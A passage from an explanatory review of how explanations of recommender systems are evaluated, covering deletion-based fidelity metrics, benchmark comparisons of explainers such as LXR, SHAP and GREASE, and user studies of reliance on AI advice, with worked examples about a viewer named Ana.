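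The network uses the sentences to make its prediction, so they can influence it, unlike a justification added afterwards. But a sentence can improve a prediction without being true. In one example, a consumer had visited a hotel and four restaurants, all apparently Japanese, and the candidate was a Thai restaurant. The reason against it was that she wanted traditional Japanese food and "wants to escape the busy city life". Nothing in her five visits supports the second part. The network gave this sentence much more attention than the reason in favour (0.87 against 0.23) and predicted a rating of 1.14, close to the actual rating of 1. Since the network received the sentence as eight numbers, a reader cannot tell whether the invented part helped the prediction.

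RecPIE trains the language model itself, rewarding explanations that make the predictions more accurate. *Explainable CTR Prediction via LLM Reasoning* (2024) also derives rewards from a prediction task, in this case predicting clicks. Such rewards should discourage invented reasons that make the predictions less accurate, but they don't discourage those that have no effect on accuracy or improve it.

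### Checking the text against the recommender

Developers have often judged generated explanations by their similarity to human reviews. Kabongo and Guigue used a language model to break Amazon reviews into single statements, such as that a sweater has a cute design, and then checked whether the reviews supported each statement made by six text generators. The generators scored between 0.81 and 0.90 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, but on average the reviews supported only 4% to 33% of their statements, depending on the generator and the type of product.

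An explanation can match the review perfectly and still not be faithful. The buyer wrote about the cheap material after the sweater arrived, and a recommender that uses only purchase records cannot have based its recommendation on the material.

Checking facts about the item has a similar limit. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommenders built on language models, tests faithfulness partly by comparing the attributes named in an explanation with the item's catalogue entry. This catches an explanation that calls a comedy a thriller, but it cannot detect one that names the right genre when the recommender ignored genre.

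A language model's rating is no better as a test of faithfulness, because the rater usually has no information about the recommender. In the study by Wardatzky and colleagues, the raters were given three films from the user's history, the recommended film and the explanation. They often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, never reached 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The explanations also affected how the raters scored the films themselves. One language model's average rating for the quality of the same recommendations ranged from 1.33 to 3.11, depending on which prompt had produced the explanations.

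In Ana's case, a check against the catalogue would even favour the wrong sentence.

| Check | "Because you watched C" | "Because you watched A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ana watch what the sentence names? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it share a genre with X? | Yes | No |
| What does X score without it? | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Does the service still recommend X? | Yes | No |

Only the last two rows require running the recommender. This test is easy when an explanation names particular films. If the explanation is "you like slow-burning suspense", someone must first decide which of Ana's films count as suspense, and it may pass with one selection and fail with another.

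## How is the quality of an explanation measured, and which methods score best?

Researchers can test a single explanation by deleting the films it names and running the recommender again. To compare explainers, they repeat this test over thousands of recommendations and turn the results into scores. These scores can show whether an explanation fits the recommender, but not whether it is useful to anyone, because they don't involve human judges.

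Such tests are still rare outside specialist work. Of the 13 studies that Petraitytė and Slotkienė reviewed, ten used SHAP and eight used LIME, but only one reported a score for fidelity to the model.

### Deleting a history in order of importance

An attribution puts a user's past actions in order of importance. POS-P (positive perturbation) deletes them in that order, most important first, and measures how long the recommended item stays on the top-K list. Nguyen and colleagues define it for one user and one item i as

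POS-P@K = (1/T) · Σ 1[rank(i, xₜ) ≤ K], summed over the steps t = 1 to T

Here xₜ is the history after step t, and the bracket equals 1 if the item is still on the list and 0 otherwise. Each step deletes another 1/T of the original history. A low score is good because the item should drop off the list early. NEG-P (negative perturbation) uses the same formula but deletes the least important actions first, so a high score is good.

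For Ana, K is 1 and three steps delete her three films. Suppose an explainer ranks them A, B, C. POS-P then deletes A first and NEG-P deletes C first.

| Step | Left in the POS-P test | Score of X | X on the list? | Left in the NEG-P test | Score of X | X on the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | 0.70 | Yes | A and B | 0.75 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 0.20 | No | A | 0.65 | Yes |
| 3 | none | 0.10 | No | none | 0.10 | No |

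X survives one step out of three in the first test and two in the second, so POS-P is 1/3 and NEG-P is 2/3. No explainer could do better for Ana, because deleting any one item never removes X and deleting them all always does. A random deletion order would average 5/9 on both measures.

Both measures use only the order of the films, so a good POS-P does not show that the credit amounts are right. For example, Shapley values and single-deletion credits rank Ana's films in the same order and get the same scores, although one gives film A 0.317 and the other 0.10.

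Nguyen and colleagues remove a user's interactions in ten steps. A viewer with 95 films loses nine or ten of them in the first step, so the test cannot be used to check whether the first two or three films, the ones a service would show, are the right ones. For an Amazon fashion customer with five or six interactions, one step is about half an interaction.

In *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025) object that such fixed percentages make the test inconsistent between users, that it averages over the whole history when a short explanation is what matters, and that it mixes actions that support an item with actions that count against it. For example, if Ana had watched a film that lowers X's score, NEG-P would delete it early and X would rise, so NEG-P would look good partly because of a film that does matter. Their proposed measures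 leave such films out and fix the number of actions in the explanation.

### Testing only the top few actions

Barkan and colleagues use measures of this kind. They take the few actions with the most credit and compute

- DEL = the item's score without those actions, divided by its original score;
- INS = the item's score with only those actions, divided by its original score;
- CDCG = 1 / log₂(1 + the item's rank without those actions).

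DEL and CDCG should be low and INS high. For Ana, assuming that X falls to second place once A and B are gone, they are:

| Films in the explanation | DEL | INS | CDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| A and B | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

An explanation that names only Film A scores well on INS and badly on DEL, because Film A is sufficient for the recommendation but not necessary. The same explainer can therefore look good or bad depending on which metric a researcher reports.

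The ratios also mean different things for different recommenders. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M, the four films that SPINRec ranks highest give an INS of 0.88. With the autoencoder, the top four give an INS of 4.5, so the recommended film scores 4.5 times as high for someone who has watched only those four films as for the actual user. This is presumably because the autoencoder's probabilities add up to a fixed total, and a long, varied history spreads that total over more films.

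### Does the proposed removal work?

A counterfactual explanation is a set of actions, so the natural test is to remove them. PN-S (probability of necessity, single) is 1 if the item then leaves the top-K list and 0 if it stays, and its average over many explanations is a success rate. For Ana, removing A scores 0 and removing A and B scores 1, but removing all three films also scores 1, so PN-S means little unless the number of removals is reported with it.

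That average can also be misleading, because an empty set counts as zero and makes an explainer that found nothing look concise. On the Amazon data of Nguyen and colleagues, PRINCE removed 0.43 interactions on average, so at least 57% of its explanations were empty.

An explainer can also look for a single set that pushes every item off the list at once. At this list level, PN-S is the share of the K items that leave. A further measure, PN-R, also counts where the remaining ones end up:

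PN-R@K = 1 − [ Σ 1/log₂(r + 1) ] / [ Σ 1/log₂(k + 1) ]

The numerator sums over the new ranks r of the original items that are still on the list, and the denominator sums over all positions k from 1 to K. If two items leave a top-three list, PN-S is 0.67 whatever the remaining item's rank, while PN-R is 0.53 if that item now ranks first and 0.77 if it ranks third.

### Concentration, stability and running time

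For attributions, which contain no set to count, Nguyen and colleagues measure sparsity with the Gini index, familiar from statistics on income. They rescale the credits of a history with n actions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, sort them from small to large as m₁ to mₙ, and compute

Gini = 1 − 2 · Σ (mₖ / Σm) · (n − k + 0.5) / n

A mask of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 for Ana's films becomes 1, 1 and 0, which gives a Gini index of 0.33. An explainer that gave all the credit to A would score 0.67, although B matters just as much. The index is therefore higher when credit is concentrated, even if the credit is misplaced. Its maximum for n past actions is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.80 for five actions and 0.99 for 95, so it is also a poor way to compare people with short and long histories.

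Stability can mean that an explanation stays the same when the random seed changes, which Anelli and colleagues tested for LIME-RS, or when the user's history changes slightly, which Zhang and Friedman tested for generated texts.

Nguyen and colleagues study whether the ranking of explainers stays the same when the dataset, the recommender or the position of the item changes. The standard deviations in their tables measure how much scores differ between users and items, not whether a second run would give Ana the same explanation.

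Running time is the simplest measure, but the usual figure excludes the training time of methods such as LXR, which train a second network beforehand.

### Eleven explainers under one protocol

Most developers tested their explainers on data, recommenders and measures they chose themselves. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same tests on eleven explainers in a benchmark presented at the information retrieval conference SIGIR in July 2026. The benchmark covers six recommenders and three datasets: Amazon fashion, MovieLens 1M and Yahoo music. For each test, the researchers sampled 500 users and explained each user's top three and top five recommendations, so the item-level results for the top three are based on 1,500 recommendations.

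Four of the explainers produce attributions for recommenders that take one user's history as input. The table gives these explainers' results with matrix factorisation, for items in the top three.

| Explainer | Amazon POS-P | Amazon NEG-P | MovieLens POS-P | MovieLens NEG-P | Yahoo POS-P | Yahoo NEG-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXR | 0.116 | 0.181 | 0.133 | 0.496 | 0.153 | 0.545 |
| LIME-RS | 0.147 | 0.150 | 0.151 | 0.600 | 0.197 | 0.521 |
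| SHAP | 0.131 | 0.158 | 0.181 | 0.498 | 0.247 | 0.429 |
| ACCENT | 0.149 | 0.145 | 0.189 | 0.545 | 0.247 | 0.438 |

LXR has the best POS-P everywhere. On the two larger datasets, it also concentrates its credit more than the other methods do, with a Gini index on MovieLens of about 0.70, against 0.39 for SHAP, 0.27 for LIME-RS and 0.17 for ACCENT. But it has the worst NEG-P on MovieLens. One likely reason is that its training pushes most credits towards zero, so the unimportant films are hard to tell apart from the slightly important ones.

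Some of the differences between methods are small. LXR leads LIME-RS by 0.018 in POS-P on MovieLens, while individual scores have standard deviations above 0.2. Even if all 1,500 explanations were independent, the lead would be only about twice its standard error.

On the Amazon data, deleting the interactions that ACCENT ranked highest kept the item on the list slightly longer than deleting those it ranked lowest. LIME-RS did little better. For customers with five or six interactions, both methods were almost useless for identifying which ones mattered.

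Several SHAP figures elsewhere in the published table look misplaced. On Yahoo, standard deviations are around 0.3 for single-item scores and below 0.2 for whole-list scores. SHAP's show the reverse pattern for single items in the top five and for whole top-three lists, as if the two sets of entries had been swapped. Its Amazon row has a similar irregularity. Nguyen and colleagues report that SHAP beats LXR on NEG-P for whole top-three lists on Yahoo, with 0.485 against 0.450. If the entries were swapped by mistake, SHAP's correct score is 0.375 and LXR leads there too. The top-three results for single items, in the table above, show no such irregularity.

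### Eleven films or one?

Explainers differ far more when the task is to select a set of interactions to remove. Each cell below gives the share of top-three items that left the list and the average number of interactions removed, again with matrix factorisation.

| Explainer | Amazon | MovieLens | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXR | 74%, 1.8 removed | 81%, 11.2 removed | 71%, 2.5 removed |
| ACCENT | 26%, 0.5 removed | 18%, 1.0 removed | 27%, 0.9 removed |
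| PRINCE | 21%, 0.4 removed | 14%, 10.3 removed | 17%, 4.0 removed |

On MovieLens, LXR succeeded more than four times as often as ACCENT, but it removed eleven times as many films. ACCENT almost always stopped after one film because it aims only to change the top recommendation. The attribution results suggest that the number of films removed explains much of the difference in success. In the POS-P test, which deletes the same number of films for both methods, the film remained recommended for an average of 1.3 of the ten steps with LXR's order and 1.9 with ACCENT's.

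A list of eleven films is too long to read under a film poster, and a single film that is the wrong answer four times out of five is worse than no explanation. PRINCE does badly on both measures, but its developers made it for random walks, not matrix factorisation.

Of the three, only LXR can work on a whole list at once. On MovieLens, it cleared an average of 79% of the items in the top three by removing 16 films, and 75% of those in the top five by removing 19.

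Items ranked first were harder to displace than items ranked lower. The difference was clear on MovieLens and Yahoo but less clear on Amazon. Nguyen and colleagues had expected this because items near the bottom of a list usually have smaller leads over competing items. A service that explains only its top recommendation is therefore likely to get worse results than these averages.

### Autoencoders and diffusion models

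Matrix factorisation is not a deep recommender, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested the autoencoder and the diffusion recommender DiffRec. They present these results only as charts, and only for Amazon. The autoencoder's scores were close to those for matrix factorisation, and LXR again had a strong POS-P. For DiffRec, LIME-RS did best by a large margin, so a method that does well with one recommender evidently won't necessarily do well with another.

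Barkan and colleagues give figures for two neural recommenders. SPINRec leads on both MovieLens and Yahoo, measured on each by the share of deletion steps after which the item is still in the top five.

| Explainer | Autoencoder | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.280 | 0.238 |
| FIA | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Path integration without sampling | 0.320 | 0.250 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.362 | 0.253 |
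| LXR | 0.393 | 0.267 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.402 | 0.456 |
| ACCENT | 0.541 | 0.312 |
| LIME-RS | 0.576 | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.605 | 0.561 |

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values quickly by passing credit backwards through the network. DeepSHAP, FIA and plain path integration all beat LXR here, and also on MovieLens and with matrix factorisation. The SIGIR benchmark included none of these three methods; LXR came first there, ahead of LIME-RS, SHAP and ACCENT. A service that can compute gradients has better options than LXR if it can spare the time.

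In Barkan and colleagues' tests on Yahoo, deleting the four actions that SPINRec ranked highest failed to remove the item from the top five in 50% of cases for the autoencoder and 46% for neural collaborative filtering. On MovieLens, it failed in 69% and 64% of cases. The difference may come from the length of the histories, which average about 27 songs on Yahoo and 95 films on MovieLens in Nguyen and colleagues' versions of the datasets.

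### Graph networks

The SIGIR benchmark compared seven versions of the graph explainers, counting C2Explainer twice, with and without permission to add links. CLEAR in this table generates altered graphs with an autoencoder and is unrelated to Nisimov's method of the same name. The recommender is LightGCN, and the cells show success rates for top-three items and the average number of links changed.

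| Explainer | Amazon | MovieLens | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREASE | 85%, 5 links | 19%, 33 links | 27%, 24 links |
| CLEAR | 63%, 9 links | out of memory | out of memory |
| C2Explainer | 61%, 157 links | 98%, 222,185 links | out of memory |
| UNR-Explainer | 58%, 1.9 links | 19%, 1.2 links | 24%, 1.5 links |
| CF² | 54%, 25 links | 55%, 62,125 links | 53%, 19,813 links |
| C2Explainer, removals only | 48%, 91 links | 89%, 9,785 links | out of memory |
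| CF-GNNExplainer | 45%, 1.1 links | 37%, 4.6 links | out of memory |

GREASE scores far higher than the other methods on Amazon but lowest on MovieLens. The most successful method on MovieLens changed 222,185 links, equal to 39% of all the interactions in the data. Changing that many links would probably move many items, whichever links were chosen. Nguyen and colleagues' tables include no random removal of the same size, so the method's 98% success rate cannot be attributed to a good choice of links.

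On the small dataset, UNR-Explainer dislodged more items than CF² while changing less than a tenth as many links. On MovieLens and Yahoo, no method combined high success with few changes.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested two other graph recommenders on the Amazon data: GFormer, which adds a transformer to the graph, and SimGCL, which trains on randomly altered representations of the graph. GREASE and CLEAR ranked first and second for single items with both recommenders, as they had with LightGCN. GREASE again scored best for whole lists, though the explainers' scores were nearly equal with GFormer. The ranking of explainers therefore varied less across graph networks than between matrix factorisation and diffusion, but the evidence comes from 6,973 interactions.

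They found the scores for single items and for whole lists largely consistent. One exception was CLEAR on Amazon, which ranked second for single items but last for whole top-three lists. However, some of the agreement is not independent evidence. C2Explainer's success rates and numbers of changes on MovieLens are identical at both levels, presumably because the same changes were used for both.

Another test restricted which links the explainers could use. Limiting them to the neighbourhood of the user and the item worsened the results of CF² and C2Explainer but made little difference to GREASE, CF-GNNExplainer and UNR-Explainer when they explained single items. Allowing only links on short paths between user and item often worked worse than allowing only the user's own actions. A service that keeps other users' viewing history out of its explanations may therefore lose less explanation quality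 than one would expect, given that the network uses the whole graph.

The running times differ even more than the success rates. Each running time is the average number of seconds per explanation for an item in the top five, on two graphics processors.

| Explainer | Recommender | Amazon | MovieLens | Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXR, after training | Matrix factorisation | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
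| LIME-RS | Matrix factorisation | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| ACCENT | Matrix factorisation | 0.205 | 0.304 | 0.213 |
| PRINCE | Matrix factorisation | 0.161 | 0.311 | 0.421 |
| SHAP | Matrix factorisation | 0.111 | 0.732 | 1.254 |
| UNR-Explainer | LightGCN | 0.8 | 29 | 213 |
| GREASE | LightGCN | 6.7 | 98 | 349 |
| CF² | LightGCN | 4.1 | 163 | 946 |

CF² takes almost 16 minutes to explain one song on Yahoo and 28 minutes to explain a whole top-five list. That is fast enough for an engineer investigating a complaint, but too slow for a listener who asks why a song was recommended.

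### Histories that nobody has

Deletion tests, like LIME's random sampling, run the recommender on histories that no user has. By the end of a POS-P test, the history is empty. If the network behaves oddly on such inputs, an explainer may score well for predicting that odd behaviour.

This objection is more serious for some claims than for others. "Without A and B, this network would not recommend X" is a claim about an altered history, so running the network on that history settles it, however strange the history is. The objection is stronger against an attribution, which is supposed to describe the network's behaviour on Ana's real history. Fixed-length tests reduce the problem because they delete only two to four actions. A short history is also not unusual in itself, since the average Amazon customer in the benchmark has a short history.

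Another solution is to train a network on inputs with gaps, as Pandey and colleagues did in their tests of sequence models. However, the explanation then comes from one network and the test uses another, so either could cause a failure.

Retraining without the deleted actions avoids the artificial input, but it has to start from scratch. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* tried a faster version on factorisation machines, a relative of matrix factorisation. It trained the model on all the data, then dropped one interaction and trained a little longer. Explanations based on this did worse than those based on influence functions, because the model had already learned from the interaction and further training did not undo this.

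### Explainers trained on the test

High scores are less impressive when a method was trained or tuned for the measures used to judge it. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2024) introduced LXR together with new measures based on deleting past actions and checking how the recommendation changes, a procedure also used in LXR's training. SPINRec's selection step raises the same concern. In the SIGIR benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues tuned the settings of every method for POS-P and PN-S, two of the measures they then reported.

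Training a method for fidelity is fair because fidelity is the goal, but only if the measure captures it, which is disputed. The results are a better defence of LXR. Path integration without sampling, FIA and DeepSHAP never train on a deletion measure, yet they beat LXR in all the comparisons that use Barkan and colleagues' top-five measure, so training on such a measure evidently doesn't guarantee the best score. Nguyen and colleagues, a separate group, also confirmed LXR's advantage over LIME-RS, SHAP and ACCENT on POS-P.

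Researchers can also check deletion tests against an outside standard, such as Chanson and colleagues' artificial recommenders with known rules. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, instead compared a deletion measure with an online user study. They wanted to replace user studies, which are slow, expensive and open to bias. Agreement with users would support using the measure as a stand-in for their opinions, but it would be weak evidence of fidelity, because users cannot see inside the network.

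### Better recommenders can make explainers look worse

*On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) also compared explainers across recommenders of different quality. It used neural collaborative filtering and factorisation machines on MovieLens and Yelp, and measured the share of explanations that changed the recommendation and the explanations' average size. The explainers did worse when the recommendations were more accurate. The paper concludes that a correct recommendation is harder to explain than a wrong one.

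Ana's case shows how this can happen without any change in the explainer. Suppose another recommender gives X the same scores but gives Y 0.72 instead of 0.60. Deleting A alone then removes X, so POS-P improves from 1/3 to 0. If Y really is the worse film for Ana, the same ranking of her films looks more faithful under the recommender that separates X and Y less clearly. A well-founded recommendation may also rest on many past actions, in which case deleting only a few of them will not remove it.

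NEG-P moves the other way in this example. With Y at 0.72, X keeps its place when C is removed but loses it when B is removed too, so NEG-P falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The difference between the two measures stays at 1/3, which is not guaranteed in general but is a reason to report both.

The two large comparisons illustrate how little a score means on its own. Both include matrix factorisation on MovieLens and a deletion test for the top five:

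| Explainer | Nguyen and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LXR | 0.153 | 0.457 |
| LIME-RS | 0.166 | 0.644 |
| ACCENT | 0.209 | 0.707 |
| SHAP | 0.218 | 0.812 |

LXR's score in the second column is more than twice as bad as SHAP's in the first, yet both columns rank the four methods in the same order. Barkan and colleagues explain only each user's top recommendation, which is the hardest to dislodge, and this may account for part of the gap. The two groups also trained their own recommenders. So the usual reply to the objection is right that researchers should compare explainers on the same trained recommender, users and items, and ignore absolute scores. Such a comparison does not show whether an explainer is good enough to use.

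### Which explainer for which recommender?

The evidence behind the choices below is uneven. Autoencoders have figures from two datasets, whereas the choice for diffusion models rests on one chart.

| Recommender | Suitable explainer | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, with very many recommendations to explain | LXR | Gradients and many users' histories | Training a second network, then about 0.002 seconds each | Names about 11 films on MovieLens; a new recommender may need a new explainer |
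| Autoencoder, or another network that reads the history | SPINRec; plain path integration if time is short | Gradients; SPINRec also needs other users' histories | About ten paths, each with its own deletion tests | Chooses explanations by the kind of measure that grades it |
| Network with a learned vector for each user | ACCENT, then a check by retraining | Parameters and training data | Under a second, plus the retraining | Before the check, wrong in about 43% of cases for neural collaborative filtering |
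| Sequence model | Integrated gradients | Gradients | One gradient calculation per step along the path | Good scores are averages and can hide poor single explanations |
| Diffusion model | LIME-RS | Scores only | Many runs of a network that may itself be slow | Tested on one small dataset; results can change with the random seed |
| Graph network, small dataset | GREASE | The graph and the learned vectors | About 7 seconds | Success falls from 85% to 19% on MovieLens |
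| Graph network, large dataset | UNR-Explainer | The graph, and the ability to rerun the network on altered versions | 29 to 213 seconds | Dislodges the item in only about one case in five |
| Network that an outsider can only query | SHAP for short histories, LIME for long ones | Scores only | Up to 5,000 runs per explanation | The credits are estimates |
| Language model | Delete the items that its explanation names and ask again | Ability to change the prompt | One extra run per test | Checks a stated reason but does not find a better one |

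## How can one tell whether a person's judgement has improved?

Fidelity scores involve no human decisions, so to learn whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to observe people making decisions and compare those decisions with a standard of what was right. A film viewer can supply that standard herself once she has seen the film, but for a recruiter it has to come from another source.

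### Decisions of taste

In one test, a person reads an explanation of a recommended item, rates the item, tries it and rates it again. The closer the two ratings, the more effective the explanation. If Ana expects to give a film 6 out of 7 after reading the explanation but gives it 3 after watching it, the explanation led her to overrate the film by three points. Bilgic and Mooney proposed this test in 2005, and Tintarev and Masthoff adopt it in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*.

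Tintarev and Masthoff prefer this test to several others. Asking people whether an explanation helped may only measure whether they liked it, and counting how many items they accept generally measures persuasion. Another test lets people choose an item, then shows them the whole catalogue and counts how many change their minds. But an explanation might lead Ana to choose a decent film instead of a bad one when a third film would have suited her best. She would then change her mind after seeing the catalogue, with or without the explanation, so the test wouldn't measure the improvement in her first choice.

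The way researchers average the gaps also matters. In this invented case, Ana rates three films under two styles of explanation.

| | Film P | Film Q | Film R | Average gap | Average size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating after watching | 6 | 4 | 2 | | |
| Expected rating, style 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Expected rating, style 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | +1 | 1.00 |

Style 1 doesn't help Ana choose, but its average gap is 0 because the overestimate cancels the underestimate. Style 2 oversells every film by a point but still leads her to the best one. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore average the sizes of the gaps, ignoring their sign, and also look at the correlation between the two ratings. They use the signed average only to see whether explanations tend to oversell or undersell.

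In an earlier study of theirs, users considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, and overestimates did the most damage for expensive products. But the harm from an underestimate is easy to miss. If Ana wrongly expects to dislike a film, she skips it and never learns of her mistake. A service that relies on its customers' ratings will therefore detect few of these errors.

Tintarev and Masthoff picked items at random instead of using a recommender, partly because "you will love this" is always a good explanation if every film in a test suits the viewer. Such a test cannot show whether the explanation would have helped her recognise a bad film. The drawback of random selection is that the results apply to explanations of arbitrary films, not of films on a real top-K list.

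Trying an item takes time, so participants in three of the four experiments read online reviews instead, which can only approximate the experience. Some participants declined to give a first rating because the explanation told them too little. Leaving these cases out makes a poor explanation look better than it is. In one experiment, people who were given only a generic explanation, such as that a film was among the most popular on a website, declined 56% of the time.

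### Decisions at work

A recruiter's choice between two candidates could be judged by a later outcome, such as how well the new employee is doing after a year, since a second rating of her own cannot settle whether she chose well. But this outcome exists only for the candidate she hired, and it also depends on things she could not have known, such as who would manage him.

Lending has the same problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) used records of 1.3 million loans that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on. The records cover only approved applicants, so they cannot show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The researchers therefore compared participants' decisions with a model's estimate of the better option, which may be wrong.

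The other standard is the judgement of experts, who can also assess the rejected candidate. However, experts disagree and may share the recruiter's prejudices. If their past choices were part of the recommender's training data, this standard will also favour the recommender.

Many laboratory studies avoid both problems by using questions with known answers. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by online workers. The researchers knew which reviews were fake, but spotting them may have little in common with choosing a colleague.

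### Following and overriding

With a standard in place, researchers can sort decisions by whether the recommendation was right and whether the person followed it. Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and overriding wrong ones. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Complementary performance means that the person and the system together decide better than either alone. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" much more strictly, only for teams that reach complementary performance.

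Suppose a recruiter decides 100 times which of two candidates to invite, and a system recommends one of them each time. If p is the share of recommendations that are right, f the rate at which she follows right ones and w the rate at which she overrides wrong ones, then

share of right decisions = p · f + (1 − p) · w

When there are only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) therefore treats appropriate reliance and decision accuracy as the same measure. The two can differ when people choose from a film catalogue, because a viewer who rejects one bad film may pick another.

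Suppose the recruiter follows 70% of correct recommendations and overrides 40% of wrong ones, and explanations change these rates to 75% and 35%. The table shows the results for a good system and a poor one.

| System right in | Explanations | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Right decisions | Agreements with system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cases | No | 56 | 8 | 64 | 68 |
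| 80 cases | Yes | 60 | 7 | 67 | 73 |
| 40 cases | No | 28 | 24 | 52 | 64 |
| 40 cases | Yes | 30 | 21 | 51 | 69 |

Explanations lead her to make three more right decisions with the good system and one fewer with the poor one. Yet her ability to tell right advice from wrong is the same in all four rows. Without explanations, she follows right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. With them, the rates are 75% and 65%, still ten points apart. The explanations only make her agree more often, which helps if the system is right more than half the time and hurts if it is right less than half the time. Researchers who tested only the good system could easily mistake this extra agreement for better judgement.

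Even the 67 right decisions are fewer than the 80 she would make by accepting every recommendation. If she overrides 40% of the wrong advice, she has to follow more than 90% of the right advice to beat the good system.

Studies have found this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance but did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people given explanations with examples followed right advice more often and overrode wrong advice less often.

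A person's rate of agreement with a system is, on its own, a poor measure of her accuracy. In Jakubik and colleagues' test, the system was right about 8 of 12 loan applications. A participant who agreed with it eight times could have made all 12 decisions correctly, by overriding only its four errors, or just four, by following all four errors and rejecting four correct recommendations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* for distinguishing reliance from decision quality.

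### What would she have decided alone?

The recruiter may also agree with a recommendation because she had already reached the same conclusion. To separate agreement from influence, Schemmer and colleagues ask for an answer before showing the advice and then let people revise it. They calculate two rates:

- relative AI reliance = the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switches to the right answer;
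- relative self-reliance = the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps the right answer.

They leave out cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because these cases don't show whether she relied on the system or on herself.

Suppose the recruiter would get 60 of the 100 decisions right alone, and never abandons an answer that the good system confirms. Her 64 and 67 right decisions could then arise like this:

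| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, advice alone | Right in the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First answer wrong, advice right | 30 | 6 | 10 |
| First answer right, advice wrong | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Without explanations, she seemed to follow 70% of the correct advice, but it changed her mind in only 6 of the 30 cases where she needed it. Her relative AI reliance was therefore 20%, and her relative self-reliance was 80%. With explanations, her relative AI reliance rose to 33% and her relative self-reliance fell to 70%.

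The measured rate of overreliance also depends on how it is counted. Without explanations, the recruiter's final answer agrees with 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations, a rate of 60%. In ten of those 12 cases, she had already made the same mistake on her own. Her first answer was right for the other ten wrong recommendations, and she abandoned it in two of them, a rate of 20%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, of which ten assess only the final answer, ten use the method of Schemmer and colleagues, and two classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer. Overreliance rates from these different groups of studies are therefore not comparable.

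In 20 of the 22 studies, at least one experiment asked participants for a first answer before showing them the recommendation. But asking for one can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Green and Chen found that people did best when they had to decide before seeing the recommendation, possibly because a disagreement then made them think. Many real systems show the recommendation immediately, so a study that asks for a first answer may overestimate how carefully people treat recommendations in practice. Researchers can check for this effect by asking only some participants for a first answer and comparing their final decisions with the others'.

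### Four groups and enough mistakes

A sound study assigns people at random to at least four groups. One group decides without a recommendation, another sees only the recommendation, a third sees the recommendation with its real explanation, and a fourth sees the recommendation with a random explanation in the same format.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone and no recommendation | The effect of the recommendation |
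| Real explanation and recommendation alone | The effect of adding an explanation |
| Real explanation and random explanation | The effect of what the explanation says |
| Real explanation and the better of person alone and system alone | Complementary performance |

Without a group that sees the recommendation but no explanation, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the two effects within a single decision by revealing information in stages. This needs fewer participants than comparing separate groups, but someone who has already committed to an answer may pay less attention to a later explanation.

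The fourth group helps show whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or only from its presence. Jakubik and colleagues cite a study in which people followed recommendations significantly more often when these came with explanations, even if the explanations had random content. If real and random explanations have the same effect on Ana, the effect comes from being given a reason, and the fidelity of the real explanation made no difference to her decision.

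The random explanation must look plausible, however. If it lists films Ana has never seen, she will notice, and the real explanation may do better only because the random one is absurd. A fairer control lists films picked at random from her own history. Because her history is short, the researcher must also check that the random choice does not happen to include A and B.

Overriding is hard to measure because good systems make few mistakes. By the usual calculation, a study needs nearly 1,500 wrong recommendations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overriding from 40% to 35%. If the system is right 80% of the time, each group must make more than 7,000 decisions, and more still if the same people decide repeatedly. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the overriding rate was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them. The confidence interval included both a considerable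 fall and a modest rise, so the study does not show that explanations had no effect on overriding.

Researchers therefore often show participants more mistakes than the system would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was right 86% of the time, but half of the advice they showed was wrong. This measures overriding better but distorts overall accuracy. In such a study, the recruiter's change from 70% and 40% to 75% and 35% would leave her at 55% right decisions, which would look like no effect. With a system that is right 86% of the time, the same change would raise her accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A study should report both rates so that readers can recalculate the result for their own system, though people who see many mistakes may also become more suspicious than in normal use.

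### Why trust ratings are not enough

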